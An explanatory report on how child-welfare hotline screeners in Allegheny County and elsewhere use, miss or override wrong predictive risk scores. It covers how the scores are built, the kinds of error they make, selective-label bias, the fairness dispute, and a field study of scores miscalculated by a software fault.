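# When Child-Welfare Screeners Miss or Accept a Wrong Risk Score

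## How a hotline report and a risk score become a decision

Child-protection agencies in the United States run telephone hotlines that take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Before anyone visits the family about a report, hotline staff decide whether the agency will investigate. Since 2016, some agencies have shown staff a risk score when they make this decision. A statistical model computes the score from government records, and the score ranks the report by the predicted chance of a later event, such as the child's removal into foster care. The score is sometimes wrong, and agencies expect staff to notice. When staff miss an error, a child may stay in danger or a family may be investigated with little reason.

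A *referral* is a report to the hotline about one or more children in a family. Screeners are the hotline workers and their supervisors. They *screen in* a referral when they send it for investigation and *screen out* a referral when they close it without one. *Placement* is the removal of a child from home into foster care. An *override* is a decision against the score's recommendation.

Most of the evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. County officials began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services calls it the first tool of its kind in child-welfare decisions.

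### From the call to the recommendation

The process starts with the caller's account. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (Hornby Zeller Associates, 2018), an evaluation commissioned by the county, includes interviews with 12 screeners and 8 supervisors conducted just before the tool went live. Screeners said they ask callers for names, addresses, ages and family relationships, and for a description of the alleged maltreatment and the person responsible. They find this much easier with mandatory reporters, who are legally required to report suspected maltreatment, because those callers know what information the hotline needs.

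The screener then looks up the family's earlier contact with child welfare in KIDS, the county's case-management system, which screeners reported checking for every referral. If the family has an open case, the screener passes the new information to the caseworker responsible. Screeners can also use ClientView for data from other county agencies and community providers, and separate databases for court data. Some searched the county's data warehouse for nearly every report, while others did so for fewer than half. Several warned that ClientView could be out of date, for example by listing an address the family had left.

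Before the tool arrived, screeners took 25 to 35 minutes on average to gather all this and write it up. A ClientView search alone took 10 to 15 minutes, although several screeners had spent an hour or more on families with a long history. In an April 2024 brief on research into such models, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services puts the volume at more than 80 decisions a day.

The county bases its case for a score on this pressure. Before 2016 it used no assessment tool, and officials argue in the same brief that screeners didn't have time to read and weigh every available record. As a result, they say, screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk referrals for investigation and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. That comparison seems to use the model's own ranking as the measure of risk. If so, it shows that screeners disagreed with the model, but not that they were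 mistaken.

Some referrals leave the screener no choice. Pennsylvania counties may investigate or dismiss general protective services referrals at their discretion, but they must investigate certain other reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which analysed Allegheny screening decisions from 2015 to 2017, gives allegations of bodily injury and sexual abuse as examples of the latter. The study excluded 19% of referrals because investigation was compulsory, then 19% of the remainder because the family was already under investigation, which also left the screener nothing to decide. The tool had also produced no score for 7.5% of referrals because they contained too little information. Multiplying the remaining shares together suggests that the screener had both a score and a choice in roughly three-fifths of referrals.

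Before the tool was introduced in August 2016, screeners collected information and supervisors made the decision. Since then, according to Hornby Zeller Associates, screeners have rated risk and safety, generated the score, and recommended screening in or out. The supervisor then approves or changes the recommendation. The rating is the screener's own judgement. The screener scores the level of risk and the severity of the threat to the child from 1 to 3 each, and the county multiplies the two numbers. One screener complained that the rating boxes lock once the tool's score appears, so screeners can't change their ratings. The lock also preserves a record of what the screener thought before seeing the score.

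Screeners vary in how much they then use the score in their recommendations. Of 16 screeners who answered a survey two months after launch, over 40% said they used the tool consistently to inform their recommendation, and 31% said they used it rarely if at all. In a later survey, three screeners who did not use it said they had formed their recommendation before running the score. These surveys were small and relied on self-reports, but they suggest that a screener whose recommendation agrees with the score may not have been influenced by it.

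### How the first version made its score

The developers trained the first version on nearly 77,000 referrals that the county received between April 2010 and July 2014. They started with about 800 items of administrative data available at the time of a call. The finished tool used more than 100 predictive factors, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). De-Arteaga and colleagues list inputs on demographics, past child-welfare contact, public welfare, adult and juvenile criminal justice, and behavioural health. These inputs cover everyone associated with the referral, so a parent's record is used to calculate each child's score.

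Two separate models used these inputs to produce one probability each per child. The placement model estimated the chance that the child would be placed out of the home after an investigation. The re-referral model estimated the chance that somebody would call the hotline about the child again.

The tool then turned each probability into a whole number from 1 to 20. Each number corresponds to a ventile, one of twenty equal-sized groups of predicted probabilities ranked from lowest to highest. A placement score of 20 means that the child's predicted chance of placement is in the top 5% of predictions. It does not mean a 20% chance, and a child who scores 20 is not necessarily twice as likely to enter foster care as a child who scores 10.

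A family with three children thus had six numbers, and the screener saw only the largest. If *p* stands for a child's placement score and *r* for the same child's re-referral score, then for a referral with *n* children:

shown score = max(*p*₁, *r*₁, *p*₂, *r*₂, …, *p*ₙ, *r*ₙ)

mandatory flag if max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ) ≥ 18

The flag read "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still approve screening the referral out, without an investigation, if other factors warranted it. The flag depended only on placement scores, not on re-referral.

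Suppose a referral concerns one child, with a re-referral score of 15 and a placement score of 17. The screener sees 17, the larger of the two, and no flag appears because the placement score is below 18. If the referral also includes a brother with a placement score of 18, the screener sees 18, the flag appears, and closing the referral requires a supervisor's approval. If the brother instead has a placement score of 12 and a re-referral score of 19, the screener sees a higher score, 19, but no flag.

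Because the referral's score is the maximum, screeners could not tell which child or model it came from, and the tool displayed neither an explanation nor the values of its inputs. An error that raises one child's score can raise the score of the whole referral, but an error that lowers it may have no effect on the referral if a sibling scores higher. An error in a parent's record is more likely to affect the referral's score because it can move all the children's scores together. A technical fault did corrupt some of the data behind the scores that screeners saw in 2016 and 2017.

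### The rules since then

The county says in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) that it replaced the first version in December 2018. Later versions predict only placement. The county said the re-referral model lacked face validity because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. For example, a hostile neighbour might repeatedly report a family in which no child has been harmed.

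The department's current web page says that the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". Its 2024 brief says, more precisely, that the model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. Harm and removal overlap, but a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home, and a child can suffer serious harm without a court being involved. The brief also gives the thresholds, which the web page omits.

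A referral now falls under a "high-risk protocol" when it scores 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16. The screener sees an alert instead of a number, and the software preselects screening in. A "low-risk protocol", which had no counterpart in the 2016 flag, preselects screening out when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. Supervisors may override either default, and the county says they do so regularly. Referrals that meet neither set of conditions, such as one that scores 9 for a family with a four-year-old, have no default.

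Under the 2016 rules, a wrongly low score might reassure a screener, but the software did not recommend closing the referral. Under the low-risk protocol, such a score can now make closure the preselected choice for a family whose children are all 7 or older, and someone has to change that selection before an investigation can begin. Because the protocol excludes families with younger children, a wrong date of birth or a young child missing from the referral could matter as much as an error in the score.

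The score's direct influence ends with the screening decision. If the referral is screened in, a caseworker visits the family and assesses whether to open a case. The county withholds the score from this investigator and any later caseworkers so that it won't affect findings of maltreatment or decisions about removal. An investigator may therefore find nothing wrong in a family that was screened in because of a wrongly high score, but by then the family has already gone through the investigation. If a referral is screened out, no investigator checks on the family.

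### Other arrangements, and how many agencies use them

Allegheny County gives the score to a screener, who makes a recommendation to a supervisor. In Colorado, teams see a placement score while they discuss the referral, so several people can question it. According to the Allegheny department, Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado use such tools. A randomized trial took place in Larimer County.

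New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a predictive score since 2018 for a different purpose, to identify children at high risk of severe harm. The agency says its algorithms prioritise cases for employees to review and make no final decisions. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a feature sharply critical of the agency, describes a model of 279 variables built on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. A case with a wrongly low score may miss a review it should have had, while a wrongly high score draws staff attention to a family and uses up time that another case needed.

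Los Angeles County also uses a predictive tool, but StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reported in August 2026 that only a handful of child-welfare agencies had adopted the technology. Forms that workers fill in by hand are far more common. About two-thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a family of such forms, according to Allegheny County's brief.

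Federal money may widen the use of computed scores. On May 28, 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the US health department responsible for child welfare, announced a $6 million programme in *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*. The funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037), provides for ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000, each for a three-year project. Only state, territorial and tribal child-welfare agencies could apply. The uses that particularly interest ACF include hotline intake, managing staff workload and recruiting foster homes. Recipients must monitor and recalibrate their models, and examine whether their risk thresholds suit the jurisdiction, "including opportunities for clinical overrides".

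The awards, chosen from 21 applications, went to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. OFA Peer TA, the federal agency's site for welfare administrators, lists the same ten. *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), from the Indiana Department of Child Services, confirms a grant of roughly $600,000. Officials expected the projects to begin on September 30, 2026, and only some of them will sort hotline calls. Alex Adams, who heads the federal agency, told StateScoop that the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". Under that description, the staff who read a score are still responsible for catching a wrong one.

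### Agreement and override when the score is wrong

Research on automation distinguishes two kinds of error people make when they use automated systems. De-Arteaga and colleagues define an *error of omission* as failing to detect a problem, or to act on it, because the system did not flag it. At a hotline, a screener makes this error by closing a referral about a child at risk because the score was low or no flag appeared. An *error of commission* is acting on an erroneous recommendation while overlooking information that contradicts it, as when a screener opens an investigation because of a wrongly high score or a mistaken flag.

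An override corrects an error only when the recommendation was wrong. The score measures one kind of risk, and screeners may also consider what the caller said, whether the agency has recently investigated the family, and what resources the agency has. A screener can therefore have good reason to close a referral with an accurate score of 19. Agreeing with a wrong score can also be harmless. For example, if the caller describes a child in obvious danger, the screener should send the referral for investigation even when the score is too high. The table excludes such cases and covers only those in which a correct score, considered with everything else the screener knew, would have led to the opposite decision from the one the wrong score recommends.

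| | Screener agrees with the score | Screener overrides the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Score wrongly high** | Error of commission: the agency investigates a family it should have left alone. | Corrective override: the screener closes the referral and the family avoids a needless investigation. |
| **Score wrongly low** | Error of omission: the screener closes the referral and a child at risk gets no investigation. | Corrective override: the screener sends the referral for investigation despite the low score. |

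## What makes a score wrong, and why the error can stay unknown

A risk score can be wrong because the software used bad inputs (a computation error), because something happened to the child that a sound forecast had rated unlikely (a prediction error), or because the model forecasts the wrong event (a target error). During a call, a screener can check the family's records, which may expose a bad input. The screener can't look up what will happen to the child over the next two years, and no database holds a direct measure of harm.

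### Computation errors

A *computation error* occurs when the score on the screener's screen (the shown score) differs from the score the model should have produced from correct data (the assessed score). For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the live database queries behind Allegheny County's scores in 2016 and 2017 wrongly returned zeros for some counts and yes-or-no indicators. If a query about earlier referrals wrongly returned zero, the software would score a family with a long history of referrals as if it had none.

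The researchers found the mismatches by recalculating the inputs afterwards. Some had an innocent cause, because the agency may learn after the call that a different adult was responsible for the alleged abuse, and a later calculation then uses that person's history. The researchers thought these changes probably affected the score less than the false zeros did.

To detect such an error during the call, a screener would need to know which values the software had used. Allegheny's screeners could look up the correct records, but the tool did not display its inputs. A screener who found four past investigations on file and a score of 3 on the screen had reason to suspect an error but could not be sure. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, who designed the tool, warn in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) that even researchers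 cannot interpret the weights of individual variables, because the selection procedure could drop a strong predictor that overlapped with others. A worrying history can therefore produce a low score without any error. To find out whether the score is wrong, somebody has to rerun the model on correct data.

Checking a score against the records also fails when the records are wrong, because the score will agree with the mistaken record. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), the ACLU's audit of the Allegheny tool, reports that Colorado's public benefits database has had systematic errors for decades. That database supplies data to a similar tool in at least one Colorado county.

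The ratings and notes in a child-welfare file can also contradict each other. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared caseworkers' ratings on a standard risk form with their written notes for the same 2,000 cases in Washington State. Where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk on that item in 31.5% of cases. If the notes are right, the ratings also overstated risk. Where the notes indicated that a child's ability to protect itself was not a concern, caseworkers had still rated the risk moderate or higher in 45% of cases. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since a worker can record that abuse occurred and then note that a parent has removed the danger. But developers usually build models from ratings and other structured data, so a screener who reads only the structured fields may miss the evidence against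 a score.

### Prediction errors

A *prediction error* can occur even when the data are correct and the software works as intended. Douglas County, Colorado, uses a model with 460 predictors to estimate whether a child will enter foster care within 24 months. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when its data were collected, children with a score of 20 had a 35% chance of placement and those with scores below 9 had a less than 5% chance.

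Suppose that 100 children receive the highest possible score, 20, and the 35% forecast holds exactly. Thirty-five enter foster care and 65 do not, although the software did not fail. Douglas County's tool makes this easier to see by displaying the placement percentage beside the score. In Allegheny County, too, fewer than half of the children with the top score are later removed, according to the ACLU audit.

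A screener can sometimes spot one of the 65 because the caller knows something that no database shows yet. For example, a grandmother may have moved in last week to look after the children. Often, though, the outcome depends on an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a relapse eight months after the call, so the screener has nothing to notice. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast forecasting with diagnosis, which concerns a fact that somebody could in principle establish today. Forecasts of people's behaviour carry uncertainty that neither a person nor a model can remove.

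### Precision and the miss rate

Two measures describe how often a model's scores are wrong. *Precision* is the share of high-scoring children who have the outcome. The *miss rate* is the share of children with the outcome who scored low.

precision = high-scoring children with the outcome ÷ all high-scoring children

miss rate = low-scoring children with the outcome ÷ all children with the outcome

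In Douglas County, precision was 35% for a score of 20. Precision alone does not determine the miss rate, which also depends on how many children have low scores and how many of them enter foster care. In the table below, only the 35% is Douglas County's figure. The group sizes, the 10% and the 3% are invented, though the 3% falls within the county's range of under 5%.

| Score | Children | Placement rate | Children placed |
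|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 35% | 35 |
| 9 to 19 | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Below 9 | 1,500 | 3% | 45 |

The lowest-scoring group has more placements than the highest-scoring group, 45 against 35, although each child in it faces less than a tenth of the risk. This result does not require the invented group sizes. The scores are ventiles, so in the data used to set the scale, the eight scores below 9 together hold eight times as many children as a score of 20. With those proportions, a placement rate of about 4.4% among the low scorers would be enough to match the number of placements among children who scored 20.

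Both measures also depend on which scores the agency treats as high. If it treats only a score of 20 as high, precision in the table is 35%, but 135 of the 170 placements have lower scores, a miss rate of 79%. If it treats every score of 9 or more as high, the miss rate drops to 26%, but precision drops to 12.5% because the agency would flag 1,000 children to find 125 placements. Agencies have to choose between missing more placements and flagging more children who won't be placed, and a better model can reduce both errors without removing that choice.

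Overall accuracy can hide a high miss rate. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict whether children already in the system would return to their birth parents. The best model that used only risk-assessment scores was right 86.4% of the time, yet it identified only 16.7% of the children who did not return. Most children went home, so a model could be right most of the time by predicting a return in nearly every case. The study concerned a later decision than hotline screening and covered only 277 families, but the same problem can arise with any uncommon outcome.

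Developers often report a different statistic, the area under the curve (AUC). Vaithianathan and colleagues explain it as the chance that a randomly chosen child who had the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen child who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Their placement model reached about 0.77, so it ranked roughly one in four such pairs in the wrong order. AUC describes the ranking as a whole and doesn't give the precision or miss rate at any one cut-off.

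### When a low chance comes true

One case can't establish that a low score was wrong, though people naturally conclude that it was when the child comes to serious harm. In the invented table, the model gives 1,500 children a 3% chance of placement, and 45 of them enter foster care, as forecast. An investigator who opened any of those 45 files would find a low score followed by a placement, and could find the same in the files of a defective model.

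The test is *calibration*, which compares forecasts with outcomes across a group. If 150 of the 1,500 children had entered foster care, the actual rate would have been 10%, far above the 3% forecast. When a child with a low score stays at home, that is very weak evidence that the score was right, because nearly all children with low scores stay at home whether or not the model is accurate.

A child who stays at home is not necessarily safe either. Vaithianathan and colleagues note that a child may have no further contact with protective services for reasons unrelated to safety. Abuse may continue unreported, or the family may move to another county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports that, in California investigations between 2014 and 2019, most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. This makes a closed referral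 weak evidence that a child is safe, although these children may not yet have been harmed when the earlier report was made.

### How screening decisions shape the evidence

Statisticians say data have *selective labels* when a decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. Hotline data have this problem on a large scale. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of how screeners use machine-learning tools, reports that agencies in the United States received 4.3 million referrals in 2018 and investigated 56% of them. For the other referrals, about 1.9 million, no investigator established what was happening in the home.

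Allegheny County's records from 2010 to 2014 show what happens to the evidence after a screener closes a referral. Vaithianathan and colleagues looked at what happened to the children within two years:

| Screening decision | Reported again within two years | Placed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 45% | 13% |
| Screened out | 53% | 5% |

The agency learns more about a screened-out child only if someone reports the family again. For 47% of these children nobody did within two years, and the data do not show whether they were safe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), which analysed 83,311 Allegheny referrals, counts placement as observed only where the county investigated. Although 5% of screened-out children entered foster care after coming back to the agency's attention by another route, that figure does not show how many would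 have been placed if the county had investigated the original report.

The difference between 13% and 5% could mean that screeners picked out the children in greater danger. The investigation itself may also have led to placement, since a caseworker who visits a home may find grounds for removal that nobody would otherwise have seen. Both probably contribute, but the table doesn't show how much each one does.

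The designers wrote that they would ideally study what happens to children when the agency takes no action on a report, and that no such dataset exists in child protection. They partly addressed this by having the placement model predict only what follows an investigation, but a screener also needs to know what will happen to the child without one.

Ignoring the screening decision can make a useless score look accurate, as an invented example shows. Two groups of 1,000 children each are in equal danger. The model gives one group high scores and the other low scores, for reasons unrelated to danger. Screeners follow the scores loosely and investigate 80% of the high-scoring group and 20% of the low-scoring group. Among the children they investigate, 15% enter foster care. Among the rest, 2% enter foster care after a later report.

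high-scoring group: (800 × 15%) + (200 × 2%) = 124 placements, or 12.4%

low-scoring group: (200 × 15%) + (800 × 2%) = 46 placements, or 4.6%

An evaluator who compared the groups would conclude that high-scoring children are nearly three times as likely to enter foster care, even though the investigations caused the whole difference. Developers who retrained the model on these records would build that difference into the next version. Screeners using the new scores would send investigators to the same kinds of families, and the resulting placements would again make the scores look accurate.

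An evaluator who looked only at investigated children would find a placement rate of 15% in both groups and see that the score was useless. This test works only because screeners in the example chose children at random within each group. Real screeners may investigate a low-scoring family only when the caller describes something alarming. The low-scoring children they investigate would then be in more danger than other low-scoring children, and a test limited to investigated children would make a useful score look poor.

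The bias can run the other way when the outcome is one that an investigation helps to prevent. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* with 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew what would happen with and without help. In the simulation, 40% of cases would end badly without help and 4% with it. Because 55% of the cases received help, and riskier cases received it more often, the records showed a bad outcome in only 17%. A model trained on those records, which is the standard method, underestimated the danger of leaving a case alone. It appeared better than a model trained to estimate risk without help when tested against the recorded outcomes, but worse when tested against the true outcomes.

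They then used more than 30,000 Allegheny calls to build two models, separate from the county's tool, that predicted whether someone would report the child again within six months. They trained one model on all the calls and the other only on calls that screeners had closed. If the county had investigated the half of cases that the first model ranked highest and closed the rest, it would have closed nearly 50% of the cases that had led to placement, compared with 27% using the second model. The researchers' explanation is that investigations and services had reduced later reports about the highest-risk families, so those families looked safer in the full records than they would have been without intervention.

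To evaluate the models, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if the county had closed every call. For each call they calculated:

estimate = *s* + (1 − *T*) × (*Y* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *π*)

Here *s* is the predicted chance of another report if the county closes the call, and *T* is 1 if the county investigated and 0 if not. *Y* is 1 if another report followed and 0 if not, and *π* is the estimated chance that screeners would investigate a call of this kind. For an investigated call, the second part of the formula is zero, so the estimate is *s*. For a closed call, the formula corrects *s* using whether another report followed, and the correction is larger when screeners rarely close such calls.

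Suppose *s* is 0.2, screeners investigate three-quarters of similar calls, and this call was closed and followed by another report. The estimate is 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or 3.4. No child can have a probability above 1, but the closed call also stands in for three similar calls that the county investigated, and the average over thousands of calls can recover the true rate. The method assumes that the data include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. Coston and colleagues considered this plausible for Allegheny, where the data included the allegations and the workers' own risk ratings, but they acknowledged that nobody can test it. If screeners also reacted to a caller's tone of voice and the records omit it, the estimate could still be biased.

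Selective labels also reduced performance in other simulations. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the researchers hid the outcomes of screened-out cases during training, then tested the models against the outcomes of all cases. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse. Only a model that predicted the screeners' decisions was unaffected, because those decisions are on record for every case.

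The referrals used to train Allegheny's first model predated the tool, and the version that the ACLU audited, in use in 2021, drew on referrals from roughly the same period. Screeners' earlier habits shaped those records, but the tool's scores could not have. Feedback from scores into training data becomes a bigger problem when agencies retrain or recalibrate a model on cases that its scores have influenced. Agencies in the 2026 federal pilot programme will have to deal with this when they recalibrate. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), a paper on the Allegheny model written partly by the tool's designers, also describes biased data as a challenge for evaluation and deployment.

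### The dispute over placement as a target

In a *target error*, the model predicts its chosen outcome well, but that outcome is a poor stand-in for harm. For example, if a model predicts foster care placement and a child dies of abuse at home without ever being placed, a low score for that child counts as correct. Conversely, if an agency tends to remove children from a certain kind of family even when the children are safe, high scores for those families will correctly predict removal.

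To detect a target error, a screener would need evidence of danger that does not depend on the agency's past decisions, such as an injury a teacher saw that morning. The screener would also need to know how the county's caseworkers and judges decide on removals, and in which families they tend to remove too many children or too few. Correct records and a perfect forecast of placement would not reveal the error.

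The designers chose placement after considering other outcomes. One was a confirmed finding of maltreatment, but Vaithianathan and colleagues said such findings had no very meaningful definition for general protective services referrals, the type that screeners may close. Another was death or near-death, which is objective but was too rare to model. Between April 2010 and February 2015, the county received referrals about 21 children who were killed or critically injured by maltreatment more than 50 days later. Screeners had closed 10 of the 21 referrals.

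Placement was common enough to predict and, in the designers' view, serious enough to matter, because it meant a caseworker had been worried enough to remove the child from the home. The designers also wanted the score to reflect risk over a longer period than the current crisis, which screeners already focus on. Grimon and Mills, who ran a trial of a similar tool, accept that removal involves some discretion but consider it one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own data.

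The 21 cases allow a rough check on whether placement scores track severe harm. The designers could calculate scores for 18 of them. Nine scored 15 or higher, and the other nine scored below 15, which is also below the threshold of 18 for a mandatory flag. Scores of 15 to 20 cover 30% of the predictions for individual children, so finding half the cases there looks better than chance. But if the designers took the highest score on each referral, chance alone would put more than 30% of referrals in that range. With only 18 scores, changing a few would change the result.

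The designers also compared placement scores with hospital records of injuries, which do not depend on the agency's decision to remove a child. Moon and colleagues object that even this comparison may be confounded, because child-welfare staff are likely to intervene once they regard a family as high-risk. The scores will look less closely related to harm than they are if intervention prevents injuries, and more closely related if families under scrutiny take their children to hospital more readily. Hospital data are still a better test of harm than more placement data would be.

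The main critics are the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that analyses human rights data. They argue that a placement model predicts what the agency will do to a family, but the county has treated the prediction as a forecast of danger to the child. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who carried out the ACLU audit, argue that if an agency has removed children unequally by race, income or disability, a model trained on its records will reproduce the inequality and make it look objective.

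The auditors point out that the model's behavioural health records cover people who used public services but not those who paid for private care, so wealthier parents with the same conditions are largely absent. They also found people whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had any behavioural health history, and scores were up to three points higher when a history was on file. Other items, such as time in the county jail, count no matter how long ago they happened. Somebody in 65% of referred Black households had been in the jail at some time, compared with 40% of other households.

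Using records from 2010 to 2014, the auditors estimated that the county's current rules would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, against 20% of other households. The county did not comment, though they asked twice before publication. The gap alone does not establish a target error. Black children may have faced more danger, perhaps because of poverty, or caseworkers may have removed them more readily at the same level of danger. Either would raise the placement rate, and a model trained on placements cannot distinguish the two causes.

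Some evidence suggests that workers' attitudes affect what an agency records as risk. In the Washington data, Saxena and colleagues found that a parent's cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. Each additional point of concern about cooperation raised the odds of a higher rating by about 52%. An uncooperative parent may well be dangerous, but may also just distrust caseworkers. Allegheny's tool does not use this rating form, but the finding is still relevant because removal also depends partly on what caseworkers think of a family.

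Critics sometimes describe the tool inaccurately. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an aid to custody decisions, but the county uses it only for screening. The same page lists race among the inputs. The designers had tested race and found that it made little difference. The AUC was about 0.77 with race and 0.76 without it.

The auditors ran a similar test on the disputed records. Retraining the model without juvenile probation data lowered its AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing the behavioural health data, the items that never expire, or all of these together lowered it by less than 0.01. This weakens the argument that the county needs the data for accuracy. But the auditors, like the designers, measured accuracy against placements, so the test does not show whether the data help identify children in danger.

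## What screeners did when Allegheny County's scores were miscalculated

A software fault in Allegheny County's screening tool made possible the only field study of how working screeners handle wrong risk scores. After the tool launched in August 2016, the fault put false zeros into some of the calculations, and screeners saw the resulting scores when they decided real cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared those decisions with corrected scores in 2020 and published a reanalysis in 2022. They note that nobody could ethically run such an experiment on purpose, since it would mean giving hotline staff false information about children who might be in danger.

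### The fault

The errors arose in the live database queries that supplied the tool's inputs. An input could be wrongly set to zero only if its true value was not zero, so the fault mainly affected families with a history on file.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2019 FAQ describes a design mistake that may have caused the false zeros. Programmers had directed some calculations to finalised data tables, but during a call the information is still in temporary ones. The department doesn't link the two, but searching a table that is still empty could easily return zero. The original design also called for about 1,000 variables, many of them near-copies of each other, and a separate script calculated each one. When staff found a faulty calculation, they had to find and correct each affected script separately.

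The fault lasted two and a half years. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) date the repair to February 1, 2019, two months after the county replaced the first version of the tool. They also report that screeners did not know about the fault.

In a small survey during the tool's first months, nearly three-quarters of screeners told the county's evaluators that they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. They responded by telling a supervisor, checking other data or contacting technical staff. Some of those scores may have been correct, because screeners also complained that the tool ignored recent improvements in a family. Whatever screeners reported, the fault continued for about two more years. Families could not have reported errors in their own scores because the county does not let them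 see them, according to an article published by the Pulitzer Center.

### Shown and assessed scores

The 2020 paper compares decisions from August 2016 to December 2017, after the launch, with decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before it. For the later period, the researchers had both shown and assessed scores. They removed referrals that had no score or gave the screener no choice, leaving 11,802 referrals from after the launch. These contain 27,575 records, one for each child on each referral. The reanalysis uses 10,946 referrals from after the launch and 12,680 from before it.

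Errors were common but usually small. In the reanalysis, the shown score was too low for 5,836 referrals (53%), too high for 2,652 (24%) and correct for 2,458 (22%). The researchers reported that 10% of cases were off by more than five points. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data through July 2018, the average shown score was about one point below the average assessed score.

False zeros could raise a score. The county says receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, so a family's score could rise if that item was missing from the calculation. A later change in the alleged perpetrator could also raise or lower a score.

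The effect on the mandatory flag was much more lopsided, as the counts from the reanalysis show:

| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessed score required a flag** | 891 | 1,958 |
| **Assessed score did not require a flag** | 41 | 8,056 |

The software left the flag off 69% of the referrals that should have had one, and 4% of the flags it did show were mistaken. The data therefore contain many chances to observe errors of omission and very few to observe errors of commission caused by a flag.

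In 223 of the 1,958 referrals with a missing flag, the shown score was still correct. This could happen because the flag depended only on the placement score. If the fault cut a child's placement score from 19 to 16 and the re-referral score was 19, the screener still saw 19 but no flag.

### Why the two papers' percentages differ

In the 2020 paper, screeners sent around 45% of referrals for investigation both before and after the launch. In the reanalysis, the rate was 63% before and 57% after. The researchers don't explain the difference, and the smaller sample cannot account for it. If the 45% refers to referrals, it amounts to about 5,300 of the original 11,802. Dropping 856 referrals that screeners had closed, and no others, would have raised the rate only to about 49%.

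They must have counted something differently, perhaps by switching from counting children to counting referrals or by changing which decisions they treated as screening in. Cheng and Chouldechova describe an intermediate option called field screening, in which staff visit to assess whether an investigation is warranted. Counting those visits as investigations would raise the rate. The county's figure for the first version of the tool, 41%, is closer to the 2020 paper's figure.

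The two papers also measure different outcomes. The 2020 paper reports referrals that caseworkers connected to an existing open case, while the reanalysis counts referrals that led to a closed case being reopened, so a percentage from one can't serve as the baseline for a percentage from the other. Comparisons within each paper are safer, and both show the same main change after the launch, a higher screen-in rate among referrals whose assessed score required a flag. That rate rose from 58% to 71% in the 2020 paper and from 65% to 77% in the reanalysis.

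### Scores that were too low

The clearest result is for referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners sent almost 60% of these for investigation when the score was too low, compared with about 30% when it was correct or too high. Caseworkers then opened a child-welfare case for more than half of the investigated referrals in the first group and 15% of those in the second. The caseworkers had not seen the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

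Screeners also sent about 30% of the referrals with the lowest shown scores for investigation, but very few of those with the lowest assessed scores. Among referrals that should have had a flag, the investigation rate stayed roughly constant whatever score screeners saw. Even when the fault had lowered the placement score by more than 12 points, screeners were as likely to send the referral for investigation as they were to send one with a flag.

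These results show that screeners used information other than the score. Suppose two families have a shown score of 13, but one should have scored 18. The second family's records probably contain more worrying information. If screeners investigate families like the second more often, they are using the records, but the low score may still have led them to skip some investigations. To measure that effect, researchers need to compare families with the same assessed score, some with a correct shown score and some with one that was too low.

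The reanalysis makes this comparison with a regression model that adjusts for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener. Its coefficients describe changes in the odds of an investigation, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A coefficient *b* multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*. For referrals whose shown score was too low, the results were:

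odds of investigation: *b* = 0.530, so the odds are 1.7 times as high

odds that the investigation led to services or a reopened case: *b* = 1.015, so the odds are 2.8 times as high

If screeners investigate 50% of correctly scored referrals, odds 1.7 times as high mean a rate of about 63%. If 30% of those investigations lead to services or a reopened case, odds 2.8 times as high mean a rate of about 54%. On the log-odds scale, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.419 to 0.642 and 0.850 to 1.181, both well above zero.

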